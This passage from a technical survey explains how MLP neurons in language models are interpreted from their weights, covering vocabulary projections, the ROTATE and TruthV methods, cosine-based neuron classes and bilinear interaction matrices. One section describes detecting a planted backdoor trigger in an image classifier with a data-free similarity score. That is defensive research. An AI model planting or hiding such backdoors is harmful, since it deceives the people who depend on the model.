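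Intervening on neurons gives better evidence than annotation that the lists describe real effects. In 2022, Geva and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 neurons with words like "safe" and "thank" near the top of their lists and fixed their activations at 3, a high value. On 1,225 prompts selected to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The neurons' effects when forced on matched their lists, but the experiment did not measure how much they contribute at their normal activations.

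### Where the lists mislead

A ranked list shows a neuron's direct effect on the output, as if no other layer followed. That assumption is most doubtful in early layers, where dozens of later blocks still process the neuron's contribution. One explanation Geva and colleagues offered for the near-zero agreement in layers 1 to 10 is that early layers use the stream's directions differently from the output. The 2022 annotators still found concepts in every layer. Both results can hold, because a neuron that adds "this text is about drinks" may have a readable list without predicting that the next word is a drink.

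The final normalisation step causes a different problem, because it can change which tokens rank highest. Geva and colleagues projected each GPT-2 value vector with and without first applying LayerNorm, and the two top-30 lists overlapped by 64.5% on average. Dividing a vector by its size cannot reorder its list, so the differences must come from other parts of LayerNorm, such as the learned gains. An analyst can avoid much of this error by folding the gains into the unembedding matrix before projecting.

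But the model normalises the whole stream, not each value vector separately, and Gurnee and colleagues found GPT-2 neurons that act through the final LayerNorm to make the prediction more or less certain overall. A neuron can reduce certainty by adding a large component in a direction that barely affects the unembedding matrix's output, so its ranked list would look like noise. This component has almost no direct effect on the scores, but it lengthens the stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2 and the stream doubles in length, the scores fall to 2 and 1, and the odds between the tokens drop from about 7.4 to 2.7.

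Other neurons write mainly for later layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe some that control how much a later attention head attends to the first token of the text. This changes the size of the head's output and effectively switches the head on or off. To understand these neurons, an analyst has to compare w_down with the attention head's weights, not with the unembedding matrix.

Finally, a value vector may combine several groups of related words. If it is the sum of a "riding" direction and a "parenting" direction, its ranked token list mixes words from both, and the weaker words of each can end up among thousands of unrelated tokens.

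### Separating mixed vocabularies

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for finding the separate vocabularies in a neuron's weights without running the model on any text. ROTATE uses kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. As the paper defines it, kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high for a vector that strongly affects a few tokens but hardly affects the rest.

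The first check was whether high kurtosis goes with a single clear concept. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each correspond to one such concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

ROTATE then works on one weight vector w at a time:

1. Reflect w in a mirror plane, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
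2. Adjust the plane by gradient descent to raise the kurtosis of v's token scores, with a penalty for turning v away from w.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel" and mask the tokens that stand out in it.
4. Start again from w, so that the search has to find a different set of tokens.

Avrahamy and colleagues extract 50 channels from each weight vector this way. Without the masking, the search keeps returning to the same channel.

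For neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, splitting the value vector into channels adds information to a plain list of tokens. The neuron activates positively on code with comparison operators and on text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". One channel has "negative" and "positive" at its promoted end. Three others have their most notable words at the suppressed end: "wasn't" and "didn't", "until" in several languages, and "wait". A positive activation therefore promotes words about polarity, and a negative one promotes words about delay.

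Only tests of a neuron's behaviour can establish that its channels describe it. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of each neuron's plain list. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that ROTATE finds words that direct projection misses, but the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to where tokens picked at random would fall.

On the input side, ROTATE was run on the gate vectors of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, and in Gemma more than half failed. The pass rate was 17% to 25% for a random baseline and 33% to 49%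 for features from sparse autoencoders.

To test the output side, they scaled up a neuron's value vector and inserted it in place of a token, after a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever it is given. Removing a channel from the vector before inserting it cut the share of that channel's words in the model's answers by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised that share by 14% to 24% on average. The channels are therefore largely separable parts of the value vector. The test does not show that the channels act separately when the neuron fires in its own layer, because the vector enters at the start of the model and is hundreds of times its normal size.

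Avrahamy and colleagues compared their descriptions with two activation-based sets on 150 neurons from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They merged the channels of each neuron's gate and up vectors into two short descriptions, one for positive and one for negative activations. Choi and colleagues had generated the first activation-based set in 2024 from each neuron's strongest inputs and refined it by automatic scoring. The second combined the 20 strongest inputs with the neuron's plain token lists. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained a given activation, and a win counted only if the model chose the same description after their order was swapped.

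Overall, ROTATE won two to three times as often as competing methods. Its clearest advantage was on moderately strong activations, ranked 100th to 500th, where it beat the 2024 descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the 100 strongest activations from the same text collection, it nearly tied with the method that combines inputs and token lists. This pattern makes sense because descriptions based on the strongest inputs contain little information about the neuron's other behavior.

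Two details of the setup weaken the result. The judge was told to pick a description if any one of its themes fitted the example, and not to count extra themes against it. This favours descriptions that list many topics, as ROTATE's do. The channels come from weights alone, but the language model that described them also saw text examples, so the descriptions depend partly on activation data. The comparison also concerns what makes a neuron fire, not what its down projection writes.

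ROTATE can only find structure that aligns with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it misses neurons that regulate confidence or track position in the text.

### Picking out true answers from a few neurons

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) uses individual neurons to choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Its method, TruthV, runs the model on the question followed by each candidate answer and records every neuron's activation at the last token. A neuron's prediction is the candidate that gives it the highest activation. Thirty labelled questions are enough to rank the neurons by accuracy. TruthV keeps the best 0.1%, about 240 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A second version uses neurons whose prediction is the candidate with the lowest activation.

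The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten datasets. One baseline chooses the answer to which the model assigns the highest likelihood. The other is NoVo, an earlier method based on the size of attention heads' outputs.

| Model | Likelihood | NoVo | TruthV, highest | TruthV, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 49.3 | 61.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
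| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 69.8 |

TruthV also did better at detecting hallucinations, meaning generated statements that the source text does not support. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 81.1%, against 71.0% for NoVo.

The two versions of TruthV perform almost equally well, as expected from the sign symmetry of gated neurons, because flipping a neuron's sign turns a vote by highest activation into a vote by lowest activation.

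Liu and colleagues projected the most accurate value vector for each dataset onto the vocabulary and found no connection between its top ten tokens and truth. They did not examine the bottom tokens, which matter just as much for a gated neuron. Despite its name, the method makes predictions from the activations, not the value vectors. Its success therefore shows that some neurons respond differently to correct and incorrect answers, but not that they write anything about truth into the residual stream.

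The selected neurons also do not form one general truth detector. Neurons chosen using yes-or-no commonsense questions reached 42.8% accuracy on a dialogue dataset with five options per question, where guessing gives 20%. Neurons chosen using that dataset's own training questions reached 65.1%. In several of the ten datasets, the correct answer is the most plausible continuation of a text, so some of these neurons may respond to plausibility instead of truth.

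## How a neuron's input directions relate to its output direction

A neuron's two reading vectors and its value vector all have one entry per coordinate of the residual stream, so an analyst can compare them. The neuron strengthens what it detects if w_down points the same way as w_up, and weakens it if w_down points the opposite way. Gerstner and Schütze used this comparison to sort every neuron in 12 open models. The comparison needs no text, so it takes less than a minute per model.

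### Six classes from two cosines

An ungated neuron has one reading vector and one value vector. If the cosine between them is near 1, the neuron writes more of what it read; if it is near −1, the neuron writes the opposite; and if it is near 0, the neuron writes something else. A gated neuron has three vectors and so three cosines. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by two of these, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5. They ignore the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_down, because negating both w_up and w_down flips that sign without changing the neuron's output.

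| Class | Up and down | Gate and down | Effect of a strong activation | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 in size | adds to a direction that both reading vectors detect | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | near 0 | if the gate is open, strengthens whatever lies along w_up, positive or negative | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 in size | reduces a direction that it detects | 0.2% |
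| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | near 0 | if the gate is open, weakens whatever lies along w_up, positive or negative | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 in size | adds or subtracts the gate's direction, in proportion to u | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | near 0 | writes a direction that neither reading vector detects | 54.6% |

The example neuron with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), whose activation is 5.7 for the input (3, 2) and −5.7 for (3, −2), illustrates three of the classes. If w_down is (0, 1), the neuron shows conditional enrichment. It writes (0, 5.7) for the first input and (0, −5.7) for the second, pushing the second coordinate further from zero in both cases. If w_down is (0, −1), it shows conditional depletion, because both outputs push that coordinate in the opposite direction. If w_down is (1, 0), it shows proportional change, raising the first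 coordinate when the second is positive and lowering it when the second is negative.

In the simplest case of enrichment, all three vectors are the same, such as (1, 0). The neuron then adds 8.6 to the first coordinate for the input (3, 2) and does almost nothing when that coordinate is negative. But w_down can also lie halfway between two orthogonal reading vectors, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. Gerstner and Schütze call such cases atypical, and 236 of OLMo-7B's 260 enrichment neurons are atypical.

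Reordering neurons, flipping signs and rescaling w_up against w_down all leave a neuron's class unchanged. This makes the classes more robust than effective encoders, which depend on the scale of w_up. However, cosines ignore length, so one cannot tell from a depletion neuron's class whether it removes a little of a direction or most of it.

### From enrichment to depletion

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, that is, they belong to any class except orthogonal output. In layers 7 to 11, the share reaches 50%, and more than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers contain fewer neurons that write along a direction they read, and those are often proportional change or depletion neurons. The other models follow the same trend. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_up and w_down is positive in the early layers and negative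 at the end. Chance cannot explain so many large cosines, because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost orthogonal.

The models differ in the details, especially in the first layer. In Yi-6B, 68% of the first layer's neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Their share then drops to almost zero before rising to around 25% in layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B has unusually many conditional depletion neurons, which make up 17% of the neurons in layer 9 (of 16).

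Gerstner and Schütze try to explain the trend using *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which divides a model's processing into four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Conditional enrichment neurons might do the feature engineering by adding related facts to a concept that is already there, and depletion neurons might do the sharpening by removing attributes that the next-token prediction doesn't need.

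Some early neurons fit the first half of this idea. Neuron 5772 in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fires on "Egypt" and promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". All three of its vectors resemble the model's input vector for "Egypt". Gerstner and Schütze found this neuron in a quick, unsystematic look at neurons that respond to particular names, so it illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it. The match in depth is also weak support, because any type of neuron common in early-middle layers would match equally well.

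### The "review" neuron and the "again" neuron

Neuron 4737 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B is an enrichment neuron whose three weight vectors all point towards "review". Based on these weights, it should fire when "review" is already a likely next word and make it even more likely. This matches the text examples, where its strongest activation in the sample, 13.75, is on the line break between an e-book's description and the heading "Reviews". Its strongest negative activation is only −2.25.

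Neuron 9634 in layer 31, the "again" neuron, is harder to understand. Its value vector and gate vector point away from "again", while its up vector points towards it. The cosine between w_up and w_down is −0.85, so it is a clear depletion neuron. The gate and up vectors have a cosine of −0.72, so g and u should usually have opposite signs. If inputs pointed in all directions equally often, both would be positive for only about 12% of tokens.

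Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report in *GLUScope*, which presents a tool for browsing the activations of gated neurons, that both are positive for 67.7% of tokens. (The tool shows this neuron with w_up and w_down negated, so its activation signs are the reverse of those here.) When both are positive, the stream contains evidence for and against "again", and the neuron suppresses the word. The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron stops the model from predicting the similar word "again" there.

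For another 17% of tokens, g is negative and u is positive. These are the tokens, such as "once", on which the neuron reinforces "again", the opposite of what its class implies. Their activations never exceed 1.58 in size, compared with 5.12 for the neuron's strongest activation, but they are the easiest to interpret. The remaining 15% of tokens show no clear pattern.

The weights alone were enough to describe the "review" neuron correctly, but they gave the wrong sign for most of the "again" neuron's activations because real inputs are far from evenly spread.

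### How much depends on the threshold

Gerstner and Schütze describe 0.5 as a relatively permissive cutoff. Of the six neurons they studied in detail, one per class, only the "again" neuron would stay in its class if the threshold were either 0.4 or 0.6.

| Word | Gate and down | Up and down | Class at 0.4 | Class at 0.5 | Class at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| review | 0.505 | 0.706 | enrichment | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
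| well | 0.412 | 0.598 | enrichment | conditional enrichment | orthogonal output |
| again | 0.722 | −0.854 | depletion | depletion | depletion |
| these | −0.499 | −0.578 | depletion | conditional depletion | orthogonal output |
| when | 0.581 | −0.418 | depletion | proportional change | orthogonal output |
| there | −0.406 | 0.067 | proportional change | orthogonal output | orthogonal output |

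The "these" neuron counts as conditional only because one cosine is −0.499 rather than −0.501. Neurons other than these six are also sensitive to the threshold. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted all the neurons of a layer by their cosines, they found no separate cluster around zero, where the orthogonal output neurons should be. Many of those neurons belong to clusters centred above or below zero, which the threshold splits. The trend in the median cosine does not depend on any threshold, so it is stronger evidence than the class percentages.

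Neurons close to the ideal types are also rare. In ungated GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between input and output weights rarely exceeds about 0.8 in absolute value. In a neuron with a cosine of 0.6 between w_up and w_down, only 36% of w_down's squared length lies along w_up. The rest is orthogonal to w_up, so "enrichment" often means adding something related, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland".

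The neurons in the case studies are also atypical. They all come from the last few layers, and Gerstner and Schütze searched only among neurons that promote or suppress a narrow set of words, which make up about 0.5% of OLMo-7B's neurons. For most classes, they then chose the neuron with the most sharply peaked effect on the vocabulary. The conditional enrichment neurons that dominate the early-middle layers may be much harder to interpret.

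### The reverse order in ungated models

Earlier findings on ungated models suggest the opposite pattern. Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2, neurons whose output direction opposes their input direction appear mostly in the earlier layers. In 2024, Voita and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of OPT, an ungated model with ReLU, that detect a specific token and then suppress it.

Newer experiments confirm this for ungated blocks. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained models of 29 to 405 million parameters with GELU blocks. At the start of training, half the neurons had output directions that opposed their input directions. By the end, 83% did in the largest model. In models with four to twelve layers, this opposition grew stronger from the first layer to just before the middle. After that, neurons whose output reinforces their input direction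 became more common, making up a quarter to a half of each layer in the second half of the model.

Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have an internal structure quite different from that of ungated models. That may be right, but part of the contrast could come from comparing raw weights. Oh and colleagues compare w_down with the gradient of the neuron's activation, averaged over many inputs. For an ungated neuron, the gradient is the input weight vector times the slope of φ, which is usually positive on average. Comparing w_down with the input weights therefore gave the same sign as comparing it with the gradient for 96% to 99% of neurons in the small and medium ungated models.

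In a gated neuron, the gradient contains w_up multiplied by φ(g), and φ(g) is slightly negative whenever g is negative. For example, given the input (−0.5, 2), the conditional enrichment neuron with w_down = (0, 1) writes −0.38 along the second coordinate. If that coordinate rises from 2 to 3, the neuron writes −0.57, which offsets part of the increase. A neuron whose gate is usually closed can therefore have the weights of an enrichment neuron and still, on average, weaken the component that w_up reads.

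In the first layers of OLMo-1B, a gated model, Oh and colleagues found that the weights suggest strengthening where the average gradient shows opposition. They looked at the 16 neurons per layer with the strongest link between average gradient and value vector. These neurons mostly oppose what they read until the last layer, where they strengthen it instead. This is nearly the reverse of the trend in the weight cosines.

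Weight cosines describe what a neuron does when its gate is wide open, while average gradients describe how it responds to small changes on ordinary text, where the gate is often closed. Strong activations matter more for most explanations of a neuron, but closed-gate behaviour also matters, as Kong and colleagues showed by clamping negative gate values.

In both gated and ungated models, the neurons that are active most often tend to have output weights that point against their input weights. *GLUScope* reports that in OLMo-7B, a gated model, the more often a neuron's gate value is positive, the lower the cosine between its w_up and w_down tends to be. In GPT-2, which is ungated, Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency have nearly opposite input and output weights. They listed this among the results they did not fully understand, and Oh and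 colleagues also leave open why training produces so much opposition.

### Tests by intervention

Calling a neuron an enrichment or depletion neuron implies that the model uses it to strengthen or weaken something. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) did not test this and left ablation experiments, which switch neurons off, for later. The subtitle of *Weakening Neurons*, a 2026 paper by Gerstner and three colleagues, attributes "outsize influence" to this type of neuron.

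Oh and colleagues intervened on their ungated models by negating the value vectors of neurons that write against what they read, which shifted predictions towards common tokens. This shows that the sign matters, but negation reverses everything a neuron writes, including the parts unrelated to what it read. They also examined only the part of each value vector that lies along the neuron's reading direction. Prediction error came to depend on that part between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, although the pairing of reading and value vectors already differed from chance within the first hundred steps.

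They also shuffled the value vectors among a layer's neurons partway through training, then continued training. The reading vectors barely moved. Each value vector turned towards the one its new reading vector would have had without the shuffle, so training favours a particular output direction for a given input direction. But after the three earliest of four shuffles, the prediction error recovered fully while the value vectors stopped at a cosine of about 0.5 with the vectors they were turning towards. A model can therefore predict equally well with a noticeably different match between its neurons' input and output directions.

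## Reading a block from its weights when the gate is linear

Comparing a gated neuron's weight vectors shows what the neuron does when its gate is wide open, but the nonlinearity φ makes it behave differently otherwise. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies blocks without φ, known as bilinear MLPs. In these blocks, the weights alone determine which input directions drive any chosen output direction, and standard linear algebra can find those input directions.

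### From neurons to an interaction matrix

The activation of a bilinear neuron is the product of its gate and up values:

a = gu = (w_gate·x)(w_up·x)

Multiplying out the two dot products gives one term for every pair of input coordinates. The term with xᵢxⱼ has the coefficient w_gate,ᵢ w_up,ⱼ. An expression made up entirely of such products is called a quadratic form, and a square matrix can hold its coefficients. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of their two coefficients matters, and we can split it evenly between them. This gives a symmetric matrix B for each neuron:

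a = xᵀBx, where B = ½(w_gate w_upᵀ + w_up w_gateᵀ)

Now choose an output direction p, such as the unembedding row of a word. Each neuron contributes its activation times p·w_down, so the block's output along p is

p·y = xᵀQx, where Q = (p·w_down,₁)B₁ + … + (p·w_down,ₙ)Bₙ

Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. Stacking the interaction matrices for every output coordinate gives a third-order tensor that describes the whole block. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, calculate that this tensor would have about 69 billion entries for one block the size of LLaMA-3-8B's. Analysts therefore usually compute interaction matrices only for the output directions that interest them.

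Because Q is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d and eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d that are at right angles to each other. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. With eigenvectors of length one, the output becomes

p·y = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

There are no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes separately. Those with positive eigenvalues push the output along p, and those with negative eigenvalues push against it. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few input directions explain nearly all of the output. The full formula is exact, but dropping the small terms makes it an approximation.

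### The eigenvectors of one neuron

For the example neuron with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), the matrix B has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). It maps (1, 1) to (½, ½) and (1, −1) to (−½, ½), so its eigenvectors lie along w_gate + w_up and w_gate − w_up, with eigenvalues ½ and −½.

These are the same two directions as the effective encoders of real gated models, and their contributions are the two terms of the identity gu = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4. In the bilinear case, the directions also don't depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying w_up by 10 multiplies B and its eigenvalues by 10 but leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. In general, the eigenvectors lie along the sum and difference of the two reading vectors after both are scaled to length one. If those unit vectors have cosine c, the eigenvalues are (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2.

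When several neurons contribute to p, the eigenvectors usually differ from those of any single neuron. Suppose a second neuron squares the first coordinate and has the same effect along p as the first neuron. Q then has the rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), and its main eigenvector is about (0.92, 0.38), which lies between the first neuron's eigenvector (0.71, 0.71) and the second neuron's (1, 0). The analysis thus replaces neurons with a new set of units for each output direction.

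### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear readout. They used the readout direction of each digit as p and displayed the eigenvectors as images.

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive but generally respond to signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Across networks trained from different starting points, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on network size. This suggests that they reflect the task rather than chance differences between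 training runs.

A few eigenvectors are enough to classify digits accurately. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), keeping only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

The clear images depended partly on adding random noise to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used this finding to build a pattern covering only rarely used edge pixels. Adding it to images reduced accuracy more than adding random patterns did, which confirms that the network relied on those pixels.

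An eigenvector can still represent more than one thing. Its contribution depends on a squared dot product, so an image and its negative have the same effect. The workshop paper describes an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts match 1s with different slants. Eigenvectors of one matrix must also be orthogonal, even if the model's own features overlap.

### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

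A harder test is whether the eigenvectors reveal a rule that the network was trained to follow. Pearce and colleagues used a puzzle that Stephen Casper set in 2023, in which the solver has to work out why a network labels some MNIST images "true" and others "false". An image counts as "true" if it closely resembles one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with black and white reversed.

Others had already solved the puzzle on Casper's original network, using several methods and knowledge of the dataset. The eigenvector method does not work on that network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. For the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs, they found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the hidden picture.

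The result shows that the method can recover a complete rule from weights, but the puzzle suits it unusually well because its rule, "similar to this picture or its reverse", is almost exactly what a squared dot product measures. The network also needed bias terms, learned constants added to g and u, to set the threshold between the two labels. Without them, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x and cannot represent a term proportional to x.

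### A negation circuit in a small language model

A digit classifier has an obvious output direction for each of the ten digits, but a block in the middle of a language model has no obvious output directions because later layers process its output. Pearce and colleagues therefore took their directions from the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the block's inputs and outputs. They then calculated how strongly each pair of input features interacts from the block's weights.

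In a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, one output feature in layer 4 is active on words like "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions pair an input feature for negation with an input feature that promotes negative words such as "bad", so the circuit turns an expected "bad" into "good" after "not". Both kinds of input feature must be present to activate the output feature, because neither interacts much with itself.

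The interaction matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of opposite eigenvalues acts as an AND gate, as the worked neuron shows. Let its first coordinate stand for negation and its second for negative sentiment. For the input (0, 2), the eigenvectors contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. For (2, 2), they contribute 4 and 0. In the real circuit, the activation computed from the two main eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation on inputs where the feature was active, and 0.76 where its activation was large.

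Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many other features in three bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector's output correlated with a feature's activation at about 0.65 on average, and with two eigenvectors the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures again cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, so the two eigenvectors miss much of the computation.

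How simple the interactions look depends on the dictionary as well as the block, and it can differ between dictionaries that are almost equally accurate. When Pearce and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder 16 times longer, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

A sparse autoencoder identifies features but doesn't show how the block computes them. Combining it with the interaction matrix shows that computation without approximating the block, although the input dictionary can still introduce errors because it reconstructs x imperfectly.

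### Several layers at once

One can repeat the eigendecomposition through a stack of bilinear layers by treating each eigenvector as an output direction of the layer below. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. A two-layer network of width 300 has 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per output.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoided this growth by decomposing the whole network as a single object. Their method ranks the directions between layers by their importance to the full computation. In a three-layer network that reads digits from photographs of house numbers, they could remove about 70% of these directions without losing accuracy. They also measured how many dimensions the network effectively used at each of four points, and got 83 to 229 from the local weights but only 2 to 13 from the full decomposition.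 Analyzing one layer at a time therefore misses much of the structure. However, the network had no attention and was somewhat less accurate than a comparable ReLU network (85.4% against 87.3%).

### Comparing two networks from their weights

Two bilinear blocks can compute the same function with different neurons. For example, suppose one block has two neurons that write along p, one adding x₁² and the other subtracting x₂². A second block could do the same with one neuron whose reading vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), because (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². Reordering, flipping signs or rescaling can't turn the first block's neurons into the second's, but both blocks have the same interaction matrix.

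*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to define a score called tensor similarity. The score is a cosine between the tensors of two networks, weighted so that it measures how well their outputs agree on average over normally distributed inputs. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's. Computing it requires no data.

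They tested whether the score could detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Partway through training a bilinear network on images of house numbers, they began stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of stamped images but stayed accurate on normal ones. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the network saved before this change from those saved after it. Separation is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

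| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and traced it to the right output, but did not identify which weights were responsible. The random inputs behind the score also cover directions that may never occur in real data. This helps reveal hidden triggers, but two networks can score as different even if they behave alike on all realistic inputs.

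Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the score to 101 saved versions of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. The score showed distinct stages of training, while other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

### What a linear gate costs

Removing φ makes language models slightly worse for the same amount of training data, as in Shazeer's comparison. On the children's stories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for a bilinear transformer, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model's final loss. But bilinear layers run faster, and with equal training time the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

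In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with about 500 million parameters and found bilinear and SwiGLU layers "basically the same". When Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with a product, making nearly the whole model a polynomial, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs's estimate for this attention design ranges from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax, partly because the new version had more parameters. The polynomial models did much worse at a smaller size, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for standard attention. Nobody in these studies trained a bilinear model near the size of current frontier models, so the effect on performance at that scale is unknown.

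### Models with a nonlinear gate

The main objection to this line of work is that deployed models use SwiGLU or GEGLU, and, as Tarasov and colleagues note, a block with a nonlinear gate has no exact tensor of this kind. The bilinear formula still approximates a single neuron well when its gate is open. But for the input (−3, 2), the formula gives −6, while the SwiGLU neuron's activation is −0.28.

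This error is much more serious for a whole block. An interaction matrix sums over all neurons, including those whose gates are closed, so a matrix computed directly from SwiGLU weights would contain large terms that the real block never produces. Which gates are open depends on the input, so restricting the matrix to neurons with open gates would require data again, and each matrix would describe only some inputs.

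Another option is to find the quadratic function that best fits the real block. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for this fit, covering both gated and ungated blocks, assuming normally distributed inputs. In a small ReLU network trained on MNIST, a quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the output on artificial data with the same averages and covariances as the digits. Finding the exact quadratic solution for this data required too much computation, even with MNIST's 784 pixels, so they started from a simpler solution and improved it by gradient descent. They did not test a transformer.

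A simple calculation suggests that the fit could be much worse for neurons that rarely fire. It assumes a ReLU gate, which Swish resembles when gate values vary widely, and independent, normally distributed g and u with standard deviation one. If both average zero, the best quadratic fit is about ½gu + 0.4u and explains 82% of the variance in the activation. The factor of one half appears because the gate is closed half the time. If g averages −2 instead, the gate opens on only about 2% of inputs, and the best quadratic fit explains about 10% of the variance.

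A model's developers could also remove the nonlinearity after training. Pearce and colleagues did this by fine-tuning TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, although Tarasov and colleagues write that a bilinear block requires training from scratch. They replaced Swish with z·sigmoid(βz) and gradually lowered β from 1 to 0, where the function becomes linear (z/2). After 400 million tokens, a small fraction of the 3 trillion used to train TinyLlama originally, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. But the converted model is a different network, so an explanation of its weights applies to the original only if both compute their answers in the same way, which the similar loss does not establish.

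A dictionary can use quadratic forms even if the model does not. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) trained such dictionaries on the activations of ordinary language models, including Qwen 3.5. Each feature is a weighted sum of squared dot products, so it can respond to a curved region of activation space instead of a single direction. One hand-picked feature is active on years, and another is positive on "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts. Combining several squared dot products in one feature lowered the reconstruction error. These features describe what an activation vector contains, but not how the SwiGLU block computed it.

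## Sparse autoencoders: learned features in place of neurons

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because many neurons have no single description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An analyst cannot tell from its firing alone which of the four was present.

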